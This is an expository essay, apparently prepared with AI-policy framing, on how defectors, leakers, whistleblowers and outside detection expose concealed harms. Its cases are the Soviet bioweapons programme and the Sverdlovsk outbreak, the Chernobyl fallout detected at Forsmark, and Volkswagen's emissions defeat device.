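# How defectors, leakers and whistleblowers bring concealed harms to light, and how far knowledge of AI incidents depends on them

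## Who discloses hidden harms, and to whom

A concealed incident is a harmful or dangerous event that the people responsible know about and hide from those affected, the authorities or the public. Examples include a secret weapons programme and a known defect in a product still on sale. Some concealed incidents come out through outside detection, when victims, instruments, inspectors or journalists detect them without help from within. Others come out through insiders, people who know of the harm through their work for the organisation that caused or hid it. People disagree about how much the public owes to insiders, and the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have stayed hidden if the insiders had kept quiet.

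Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know more than anyone else about what their systems can do, and they decide much of what to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31% for information about how they reduce risks and 15% for information about what their models do once they are in use.

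### Defectors, leakers and whistleblowers

The usual names for insiders who speak depend mostly on the recipient, the person or body they tell first.

A defector is an insider who leaves a state's control and tells another government what that state hides. An official US definition from the Cold War, set out by the Director of Central Intelligence in *The Defector Program Abroad* (1976), covered only nationals of sixteen named Communist countries who had escaped or would not go back, and who had special value to the United States. That value could be "new or confirmatory information", but it could also be usefulness in operations or propaganda, so a person could qualify without knowing any secrets. Before encouraging anyone to defect, officials had to consider whether the person would serve American interests better as a recruit who stayed in place. An insider can therefore tell a foreign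 government a great deal without ever being recorded as a defector.

A leaker is an insider who passes confidential material to the press or public without permission. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of leaks from the US government, uses a working definition of a leak as a targeted disclosure by a government insider to a member of the media, of information that law, policy or convention generally keeps confidential, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. This excludes spying for a foreign power and signed memoirs. The definition leaves open whether anyone approved the disclosure, because Pozen thinks that much of what Washington calls leaking has some degree of approval from above. He coined the word "pleak" for these half-authorised disclosures, a cross between a leak and a plant. They complicate any count of what insiders reveal, because an anonymous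 official quoted in a story may be defying official secrecy or doing publicity for the government.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. In the standard academic definition, from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. They need someone else to act because they lack the authority to stop the practice themselves. Scholars at the time disagreed about whether a complaint inside the organisation counted as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included internal complaints, partly because a report to anyone shows the organisation that somebody has noticed the practice.

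Officials who handle secrets use the word much more narrowly. The US Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* defines whistleblowing as a lawful disclosure to "an authorized recipient". A later edition, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), explains that the law therefore does not protect an intelligence employee who gives classified information to the media or a foreign government. But according to the American broadcaster VOA, a "whistleblower-leaker" may go to any audience, including newspapers, if the information is not classified and no statute specifically forbids its disclosure.

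One person can fit more than one of these labels. Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave classified records to WikiLeaks, was a leaker by any definition. Beri and Baker (2026) also count her as a whistleblower in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, but American intelligence law would not protect her disclosure. People who argue over the label are usually arguing over whether the disclosure was justified.

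It is also not always clear who counts as an insider. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, but at least two people on those lists had never worked for the wrongdoer and detected the wrongdoing from outside: Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. AI also has outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine its records. Evaluators may see things that the public can't, but they depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish.

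### From the event to public knowledge

Five steps are needed for an insider's knowledge to reach the public. The insider must learn of the event, decide to speak and choose a recipient, who must then believe the account and publish it or act on it. A disclosure can stop at any step.

Working where the event happened is not enough to learn of it. In Near and Miceli's model, the observer first decides whether the activity is actually wrongful, and is less likely to conclude that it is when the evidence is ambiguous. Rank also helps, presumably because it brings access. Roughly 80% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's cases were mid-level employees or executives.

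Many people who recognise wrongdoing stay silent. According to Near and Miceli, people are likely to report it only if they think it is serious, know where to report it, expect the report to work and see no other way to stop the wrongdoing. They also weigh the risk of retaliation, meaning punishment for disclosing, such as dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of equity (a stake in the company) or prosecution. Companies can add to this risk in advance with a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company.

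Older evidence suggests that doubt about whether reporting will work is a bigger obstacle than fear of retaliation. Near and Miceli report a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among their two most important motives for reporting, while about 40% put protection from retaliation there. Beri and Baker found both worries common among people who did speak. Doubt that anyone would act was present in 40% to 83% of their cases, and fear of retaliation in 43% to 83%. The ranges are wide because the evidence was unclear in about a dozen cases. The fear was reasonable, since 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

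Whistleblowers often change whom they tell. Half of those in Beri and Baker's cases first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. In Near and Miceli's account, an employee who complains internally and gets no suitable response begins the process again by going public. Each attempt takes time, and the harm usually continues in the meantime.

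A recipient who didn't witness the harm then needs corroboration, which is evidence, independent of the insider, that supports or refutes the insider's claim. Intelligence services routinely check whether defectors are genuine, and the 1976 directive told American officials abroad to establish this as quickly as possible. Regulators have to sort through a large number of tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That ratio doesn't measure how many tips were true, because the awards may be for tips from earlier years and not every useful tip earns one.

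A recipient who believes an insider may still not tell the public. The Director of Central Intelligence required officials to satisfy intelligence needs before exploiting a defector for propaganda, and to coordinate any publicity with the State Department and the US Information Agency. The government thus decided whether the public heard of a defector. The complaint procedure for American intelligence employees also has no public stage. An inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, has 14 days to pass a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or misreports it, the employee may go directly to the committees after notifying the agency head. A disclosure made this way can stop the wrongdoing without ever being reported in the press.

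Beri and Baker admit that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded, because the public rarely learns of reports that failed or were never made. Any collection of famous disclosures has the same defect, so it makes insiders look more willing to speak, and more successful when they do, than they are.

### Event, cause and knowledge

An insider may reveal that an event happened, who or what caused it, or that those responsible knew about it. These facts often come out years apart and from different people.

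Bommasani and colleagues discuss the example of cigarettes at length. Doctors had noticed that smokers fell ill, and in the 1950s researchers outside the industry produced strong evidence that smoking was the cause. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and ten years later the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Outsiders had found the harm and its cause without help from tobacco companies. But they could not show that the companies' own research had confirmed the danger while the companies paid for public statements stressing doubt. Internal documents revealed this decades later.

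Harm tends to leave evidence outside the organisation's control, in hospital records, wreckage or polluted water. Cause is harder to establish, but researchers can often work it out by comparing exposed and unexposed people or by taking the wreckage apart. Evidence of what the organisation knew is in memos, test results and the memories of people who attended the meetings, nearly all of which the organisation does control. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar case in energy companies, whose internal models from the 1960s to the 1980s accurately predicted global warming while the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty. Outsiders could in principle measure the warming, but their measurements could not show what the companies expected.

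Outsiders can sometimes get inside knowledge through the courts, which can force a company to hand over its files. Bommasani and colleagues credit litigation with bringing the tobacco evidence to light. But somebody must already know of an injury before they can sue. Some events leave no trace outside, such as a weapon that a state builds and never uses, or a dangerous failure that staff catch in time. An insider may be the only person who can reveal that such an event happened.

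### Four views

Four positions on insiders recur in the literature, and they are not all rivals.

1. Insiders are indispensable, because some harms would otherwise stay hidden. Intelligence services have long thought so about defectors. The writer of *Wanted: a Word*, a letter to a CIA journal, called officers who had defected from Communist services "one of the mainstays" of American counterintelligence. Beri and Baker supply the general premise when they suggest that for many kinds of wrongdoing perhaps only people on the inside are in a position to know.
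2. Outside detection finds most concealed harms. The main evidence comes from the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, who found that employees revealed only 19% of the large American corporate frauds they studied. Bommasani and colleagues say that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify the harms of a technology.
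3. Leaking secrets does more harm than good. Pozen describes presidents, security professionals and members of Congress who condemn leaks, though he does not share their view. The Trump administration argued in its first year, as the American Constitution Society (2017) reports, that leaks weakened the government's ability to protect the country.
4. Governments should build insider reports into enforcement, with an office to receive them and legal protection for those who make them. Beri and Baker want such an office for AI, with financial rewards as well. Bommasani and colleagues support whistleblower protections alongside testing by third parties.

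A person can accept several of these views at once. Someone who thinks leaks are dangerous has a good reason to want a lawful channel that works, and Bommasani and colleagues credit outsiders with finding harms first but still want protection for insiders. The views do differ on four points.

At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were insiders, while employees revealed only 19% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues examined. These figures are compatible because Beri and Baker started from whistleblowers and asked where they worked, whereas Dyck and colleagues started from frauds and asked who exposed them. The second approach is much closer to the question of who discloses hidden harms, but it covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many stayed hidden because no employee spoke.

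Defectors often have little proof besides what they remember, while leakers tend to bring files. The less recipients can check, the more they depend on the honesty of one person, who may hold a grudge or want to please a new government.

The views also differ on the leak rate, the chance that one person who knows a secret discloses it within a year. Even when only insiders could reveal a harm, they may be unlikely to do so, and a society that relies on them will then miss most such harms.

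Critics of leaks point to the damage disclosure does to national security, and defenders point to the wrongs it has stopped. The effects depend partly on what other options the insider has. The Congressional Research Service describes the argument that employees who trust the official channel are more likely to use it, and that without such trust more wrongdoing may go unreported and more secrets may be leaked by other routes.

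## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the case that insiders are indispensable

Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme had no official channel they could trust. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes people who objected to the work but believed they could not quit without extreme consequences. Censors checked all newspapers and broadcasts, the parliament approved whatever the Communist Party sent it, and the KGB spied on the programme's staff. An insider who wanted to stop the work had to get out of the country and tell a foreign government, and nobody senior managed that until 1989.

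This makes the programme a good test of the view that insiders are indispensable. The argument for that view begins with how little outsiders can see. A laboratory that handles dangerous germs looks much the same whether its staff are making vaccines or weapons. Smithson points out that satellites can detect very little at such sites, and that the same equipment is used to make medicines, dairy products and alcohol, so an inspector inside the building can't tell much more. The organisation that runs the site also holds the records, so if outsiders notice something odd, it will give them an innocent explanation that they can't refute. The matter then stays open until someone who worked there explains what the building was for.

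*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how the Soviet government prepared "legends" in advance, cover stories that gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive purpose. If an outsider learned of weapons work on a virus, the legend would be that the staff were developing a vaccine. These stories were hard to challenge under international law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it permitted defensive research and had no procedure for checking compliance.

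The Soviet Union signed the convention at about the time it decided to enlarge its programme. It gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, an organisation that it founded in 1973 and passed off as a civilian maker of medicines. The Ministry of Defence directed Biopreparat's weapons work and also had its own weapons laboratories. Smithson estimates that roughly 30,000 Biopreparat employees worked in the weapons programme. Most of them knew very little about it, which helps explain their long silence.

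Staff of the Soviet programme learned its purpose in stages, if at all. According to Smithson, scientists at the second level of clearance were told that their research was for defence against an American weapons programme, and only those at the third level were told that it was offensive. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, reports that even Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents, learned that it broke a treaty only after he defected. In Near and Miceli's model, an observer has to recognise wrongdoing before reporting it, and Soviet secrecy made it difficult for the programme's own staff to recognise it.

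### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 68 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That would have been a natural outbreak, because the region's livestock had carried anthrax since before the 1917 revolution. The other possibility was that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

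News of the deaths took about six months to reach the West. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident, and that same month a Soviet émigré told American intelligence of 40 to 60 deaths. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001) show that the CIA considered a weapons accident one possible explanation but judged the evidence insufficient, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), its military counterpart, agreed.

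More émigré reports followed in early 1980, some describing an explosion and a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The images had been in their files for months, but nobody had known to look. The CIA soon described the evidence of a weapons accident as circumstantial but "compelling".

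By March 1980 the DIA also had accounts from four Soviet informants. Smithson says the most important was a physician who had talked to other doctors treating the patients. The symptoms did not fit anthrax caught by eating infected meat or through a cut. The informants also described how the cover story began ten days after the accident, when a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was responsible. Whether these people count as insiders is debatable. Soviet doctors worked for the state that was hiding the accident, and they knew what the patients had died of, but they did not know what went on inside Compound 19.

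This evidence was inconclusive. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine it. He noticed that the informants' reports were mostly second-hand. Under the American theory, some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten meat from infected cattle, but nobody had described the intestinal form of the disease. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 told Meselson he had seen nothing unusual. Meselson also had reason to distrust the agencies, whose claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia proved unsubstantiated.

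In 1988 the Soviet government sent doctors to the United States with autopsy data and a fuller account of the outbreak, according to which 79 people had fallen ill from eating bad meat and 17 from touching infected animals. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. American intelligence still thought the Soviet account was a fabrication. Ten years after the deaths, well-informed people who had seen the secret evidence disagreed about what it meant, as the argument for insiders predicts.

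Meselson changed his mind once he could work in the city. Moscow had refused such requests for years, but it let his team in during 1992 and 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April 1979. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April but rarely did so during the rest of the month, and the first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. The team concluded that spores had escaped from the compound on 2 April.

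American intelligence had correctly identified the source of the outbreak but was partly wrong about how people were infected. Because the deaths were spread over nearly two months, its analysts thought there must have been two routes of infection. Meselson and colleagues found that a single release could account for nearly all the cases, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

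This was good outside detection, but the team needed information that only the state could provide. The weather records came from an archive in Colorado, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so for the names of the dead the team relied on a list of 68 victims that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. The team also used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, inscriptions on gravestones, and interviews with relatives about where each person had worked.

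Meselson and colleagues, working as outsiders, had found the place and day of the accident, but they could not say what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing or why the spores escaped. They estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, small enough that the work could have been defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the quantity must have been far larger. The answers came from people who had worked in the programme. According to the National Security Archive, they said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that the spores escaped because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

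### A defector and a private protest

According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. Pasechnik later told Urban that he acted out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. He told British intelligence how large Biopreparat was and what it was for, and the British quietly shared his account with Washington.

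David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, went on all the later inspection visits and wrote about them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, from VERTIC, a London research group on arms control. He wrote that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on a Soviet weapons programme, but that only Pasechnik's testimony was credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers.

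Kremlin papers that Hoffman published show that Soviet officials saw the danger at once and prepared for questions before anyone had asked. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed a little more openness, including exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew its wording the next day. Two staff members of the party's Central Committee complained that the deputy foreign minister responsible had "no right to disclose" the subject to the officials who received the draft.

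One of those two was Vitaly Katayev, another insider, whose papers Hoffman used to reconstruct these events. Without those papers, made public about twenty years later, outsiders would know that the Soviet Union lied about its weapons, but not which ministers discussed the lie or when.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large, secret Soviet programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent a letter about the programme to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had asked for it, and to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes from it that Soviet officials lied to one another, to their president and to the world.

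It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before the letter, and Hoffman leaves the question open. Smithson writes that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan to develop new agents and build production plants. But Zilinskas writes that in the same year Gorbachev approved a secret decree to scale the programme back gradually.

Later that week James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the matter with Shevardnadze in the back of a limousine and handed him a paper on what the Americans knew. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze answered that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. At the end of July officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply, and at the start of August he gave it to Baker: "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant story that could have made Baker doubt his honesty, but he would not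 tell it.

### The visits, Yeltsin's admission and a second defector

Under this pressure Gorbachev invited British and American specialists to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, and Kelly thought the delay gave Soviet staff time to clean up the buildings and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes, which they had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

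At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of parts of the main building on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said chambers built for testing weapons were for agricultural projects. The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but without an admission of a weapons programme.

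According to Kelly's account for VERTIC, the teams had no honest Soviet declaration to compare with what they saw, so they used intelligence, including Pasechnik's description, as their baseline. A visitor who didn't know the institute's history could hardly have told a false explanation from a true one. Satellite images and other intelligence also helped the British and Americans decide whether Pasechnik himself was credible.

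The admission came from Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the accusations were true and that the anthrax had come from a military site. He banned the programme in April and repeated the admission in a newspaper interview in May. Asked why he had kept quiet, he replied that "nobody asked me about it".

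Also in 1992, a second senior insider, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme, and Kelly agreed that he had a better overview than Pasechnik. Alibek had also taken part in the earlier visits on the Soviet side, and he confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors before and during them. Inspectors could suspect the deception, but they needed someone from the Soviet side to describe it. Some of Alibek's claims about the scale of production are still disputed.

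Yeltsin's ban reassured the British and American governments only briefly. In August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, then running the US State Department, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister. They feared that parts of the weapons programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Kelly says they acted on further information from a defector. In September the three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement, under which Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

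British and American teams used it to visit four sites, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994. At three of them they found evidence of prohibited work since 1975, such as large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings. Russian negotiators limited what the teams could see. Some plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would allow access to a neighbouring site only if the teams gave up another one.

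Russia also used its right to return visits to send teams to American and British companies, and the resulting quarrel over commercial secrets drew attention away from Russia's own laboratories. Russia never opened its military sites to visits, and the talks ended in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered.

Kelly thought the visits had proved Pasechnik accurate about the places they reached, though they never produced a "smoking gun". The corroboration came from years of partial access, during which nothing contradicted the defector and much fitted his account.

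### How long the public waited

The British government did not publicise Pasechnik's defection. His name first appeared in the British press on 23 January 1993, three years and nearly three months after he defected, when the *Spectator*, a London magazine, published Urban's interview with him.

How long the public waited depends on what one thinks it needed to know. Americans and Europeans had read allegations about Sverdlovsk since 1980. Russia's president publicly confirmed the programme in May 1992, about two years and seven months after Pasechnik defected. The public waited longest for a first-hand account from the person whose evidence had prompted the protest.

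Published accounts conflict on even the basic facts about Pasechnik. Zilinskas writes that a British newspaper first identified him in 1994, but the *Spectator* interview shows that he was identified earlier. Urban writes that he defected on a business trip to Britain, whereas Zilinskas writes that he walked into the British embassy in Paris, asked for asylum and flew to England once officials had confirmed his identity. Urban interviewed Pasechnik himself, but Pasechnik was under an intelligence service's protection and may have had reasons to be vague about his route.

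The receiving governments had diplomatic reasons to be discreet. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not mention biological weapons. Hoffman notes that the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power were also pressing concerns. Kelly says that the political upheaval in Moscow moderated the pressure the West was willing to apply. Private talks led to the first visits, and a public accusation might have made Gorbachev's position worse. But private talks also let Shevardnadze deny everything to Baker without defending the denial in public.

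Some of the secrecy lasted long after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1999 a British minister told the UK Parliament the dates of the visits to Russia but refused to name the four sites, citing the terms of the agreement and rules on commercial confidentiality. Kelly named them in 2002, when the teams' reports were still classified. Alibek and Handelman wrote in 1999 that most of what Alibek had told American officials had never become public.

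A government that learns a secret from an insider can therefore act on it while still keeping it from the public, as happened after Pasechnik defected. While his evidence stayed in diplomatic channels, people living near the laboratories learned nothing from his defection, although they had the most direct interest in knowing.

### What the insiders added

For most of the 1980s, the United States had been saying in public that the Soviet Union might be breaking the treaty. The National Security Archive judges that these accusations understated the programme, though many scientists thought them exaggerated. Pasechnik added to what was known and made officials more confident of the violations. He could name institutes and say what each was for, which gave the two ambassadors something specific to protest about and the inspectors places to visit.

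The truth about the Sverdlovsk outbreak would probably have come out without him. Russian journalists were calling for an investigation in 1990, when his evidence was still secret, and local doctors were telling the journalists that they doubted the meat explanation. Yeltsin had his own grievance over the outbreak. Sick people and dead livestock had left evidence across the southern part of the city, and researchers were able to collect it once the government changed.

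Biopreparat is a harder case, because routine weapons research in a closed institute leaves no patients. Pasechnik's defection led directly to the visits, which Kelly credits with encouraging Yeltsin's wider admission. Yeltsin might have exposed the programme anyway, since he was eager to break with the Soviet past, but he complained that his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him. He would have had trouble learning about forty-odd sites without knowing which questions to ask, and foreign governments would have had no good way to check whatever he announced.

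Earlier informants on Sverdlovsk met a mixed response in the West. American agencies doubted the first émigré reports for a few months and then largely accepted them. Independent scientists went on doubting for a decade. They had some reason to, since the rumours had put the dead at a thousand, many times the number anyone later confirmed, and the informants were mostly repeating what other people had told them. Pasechnik had run one of the institutes, and his rank and direct knowledge seem to have persuaded policymakers where a larger number of distant witnesses had not.

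The concealment continued after both defections because the defectors couldn't give outsiders access to the sites, which the Soviet government still controlled. The government also learned from the protest roughly what its opponents knew. In 1992 the Russian foreign ministry confirmed the role of Pasechnik's old institute in a declaration to the United Nations. When Urban visited the institute months later, in December, its new director told him that it had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak.

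It is also unclear whether the defectors did much to stop the work. Smithson attributes the halt to funding cuts as the Soviet economy collapsed in 1991. Kelly found that at least one site had turned to peaceful work for economic reasons rather than because of arms control.

The best support for the claim that insiders are indispensable comes from comparing two parts of the programme, Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence's laboratories. Several Biopreparat scientists have described their work, and historians know a good deal about it. When Zilinskas wrote in 2006, nobody from the Ministry had told the truth about the military laboratories, and he called that larger and more important part of the programme unknown, at least in published work. The same state hid both parts, with the same police and the same habits of secrecy. But foreign inspectors entered only Biopreparat's buildings, not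 the military ones, so the difference in what is known may be due as much to access as to testimony.

Kelly and Smithson draw different lessons from Iraq, which also hid a biological weapons programme. Kelly, who inspected in both countries, thought the two cases alike because each government denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account, and then admitted only part of it. Smithson credits the United Nations inspectors, who identified weapons work among ordinary laboratories and forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. She thinks they disproved the belief that such inspections cannot work. But those inspectors arrived after Iraq had lost a war, with powers that nobody ever had over the Soviet Union. Outsiders may be able to do without a defector if they can enter the buildings and keep coming back. The British and American teams that visited the four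 Soviet institutes in 1991 had too little time to investigate the main questions in detail, and depended heavily on what Pasechnik had told them.

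## The case that outside detection finds most concealed harms

People who think outsiders find most concealed harms argue that most harms leave evidence outside the organisation. Fallout drifts across borders, patients go to doctors, and invented profits don't turn into cash. They consider a weapons laboratory that never has an accident an unusual case. Such a laboratory leaves no trace outside its walls, which is why foreign governments needed the defector Pasechnik.

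Outside detection still requires someone to notice the harm. That may be a person whose instruments were already running for another purpose, or one with a reason to check a particular claim. On this view, insiders may add detail or speed up discovery, but the harm would have come out without them. The Sverdlovsk outbreak fits this view only partly, since American analysts went back to their satellite images only because of émigrés' reports.

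### Fallout at Forsmark

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The next day rain fell over parts of Sweden and the wind blew from the southeast, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The rain brought radioactive particles down around Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the coast north of Stockholm.

Forsmark had a portal monitor, a gate that measures radiation on the people who walk through it. Kyiv Post reports that the alarm sounded shortly before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April for the first employee to arrive, and then for the next. The radioactive particles were on their shoes. But the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986) says the workers were leaving, and the magazine Chemistry in Australia says a man was on his way back from the bathroom. The difference matters a little, because radioactivity on somebody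 who has just arrived suggests a source outside the plant.

SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* recounts that the managers at Forsmark at first suspected their own reactor. They sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, and at around 10 a.m. Sweden's radiation protection institute learned of the readings. Staff also found radioactivity on the ground outside. According to Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, it soon became clear that radiation levels were up along the whole of Sweden's east coast. Finland reported something similar, and a leak at Forsmark could hardly have raised levels over such a wide area.

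The remaining possibilities were a nuclear weapons test and an accident at a reactor elsewhere. The mixture of radioactive substances helps to tell them apart. It also gives some indication of the type of reactor, because it depends partly on the reactor's fuel, design and operation. By 18:00 an analysis that Forsmark had requested pointed to a reactor, according to an hourly log kept by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. The wind was blowing from the southeast, which suggested that the material came from the Soviet Union. Christer Persson, a Swedish meteorologist who had worked on atmospheric models, later told Kyiv Post that he had alerted the authorities.

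At 18:00 there was still no news from Chernobyl itself. Moscow announced the accident that evening, two days after it happened. According to Chemistry in Australia, the Soviet authorities had no choice by then. That may be too strong, since the same government had denied the truth about Sverdlovsk for years. But people who doubted the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk had second-hand stories and secret satellite pictures, while in 1986 Sweden and Finland had their own measurements, which any laboratory in the region could repeat.

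Swedish scientists worked out in about eleven hours, without a Soviet informant, that a foreign reactor had failed. But Chernobyl was an easy case because the release was big enough to set off an alarm more than a thousand kilometres away, at a site that happened to have the right detector at its gate. A smaller accident whose fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union would not have set off an alarm in Sweden. And nobody could learn from the particles why the reactor had exploded, or what Soviet officials had known about its faults.

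### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To detect Volkswagen's emissions, somebody had to measure the exhaust of an individual car while it was moving. Nitrogen oxides from one make of car mix with those from every other vehicle on the road, so nobody could have noticed Volkswagen's the way the Forsmark workers noticed fallout, and no victim could trace an illness to a Volkswagen.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) normally measured emissions indoors, running cars on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the pattern and kept nitrogen oxides within the limit during a test, but ran the car with much weaker emissions controls on the road. Such software is a defeat device under American law. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year and had found no problem in its routine checks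 of cars already in use.

The discovery began in 2013, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in the United States. The ICCT wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving, which growing evidence had put in doubt.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable gas analysers in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed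 at or below the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The first two cars then passed the official test on CARB's rollers, averaging 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of roughly 0.043. That was odd, because the official test includes a cold start, when a car usually emits more, whereas the engineers had warmed up the engines before each road test. The engineers had also checked all three cars for faults and found none.

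Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, identified the cars only by letter, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they tested. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. Some official documents, including CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, put emissions at up to 40 times the limit, but the highest figure in the engineers' summary is 35 times.

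The road tests established the harm but not its cause, which some outsiders guessed almost at once. In the indictment reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017), American prosecutors quote an internal Volkswagen email chain from April 2014. In it, an employee warned that some people presenting the findings "suspected cheating" by a car that could tell when it was on rollers. These outsiders had the right explanation more than a year before Volkswagen admitted it, but they couldn't prove it.

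The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of what happened next, which Volkswagen agreed to when it pleaded guilty. Its engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems and the way people drove, and offered repairs that fixed nothing. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Eventually the regulators threatened to refuse approval for Volkswagen's 2016 models.

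On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for staff to keep hiding the software at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, in El Monte, California, an employee disobeyed and explained that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

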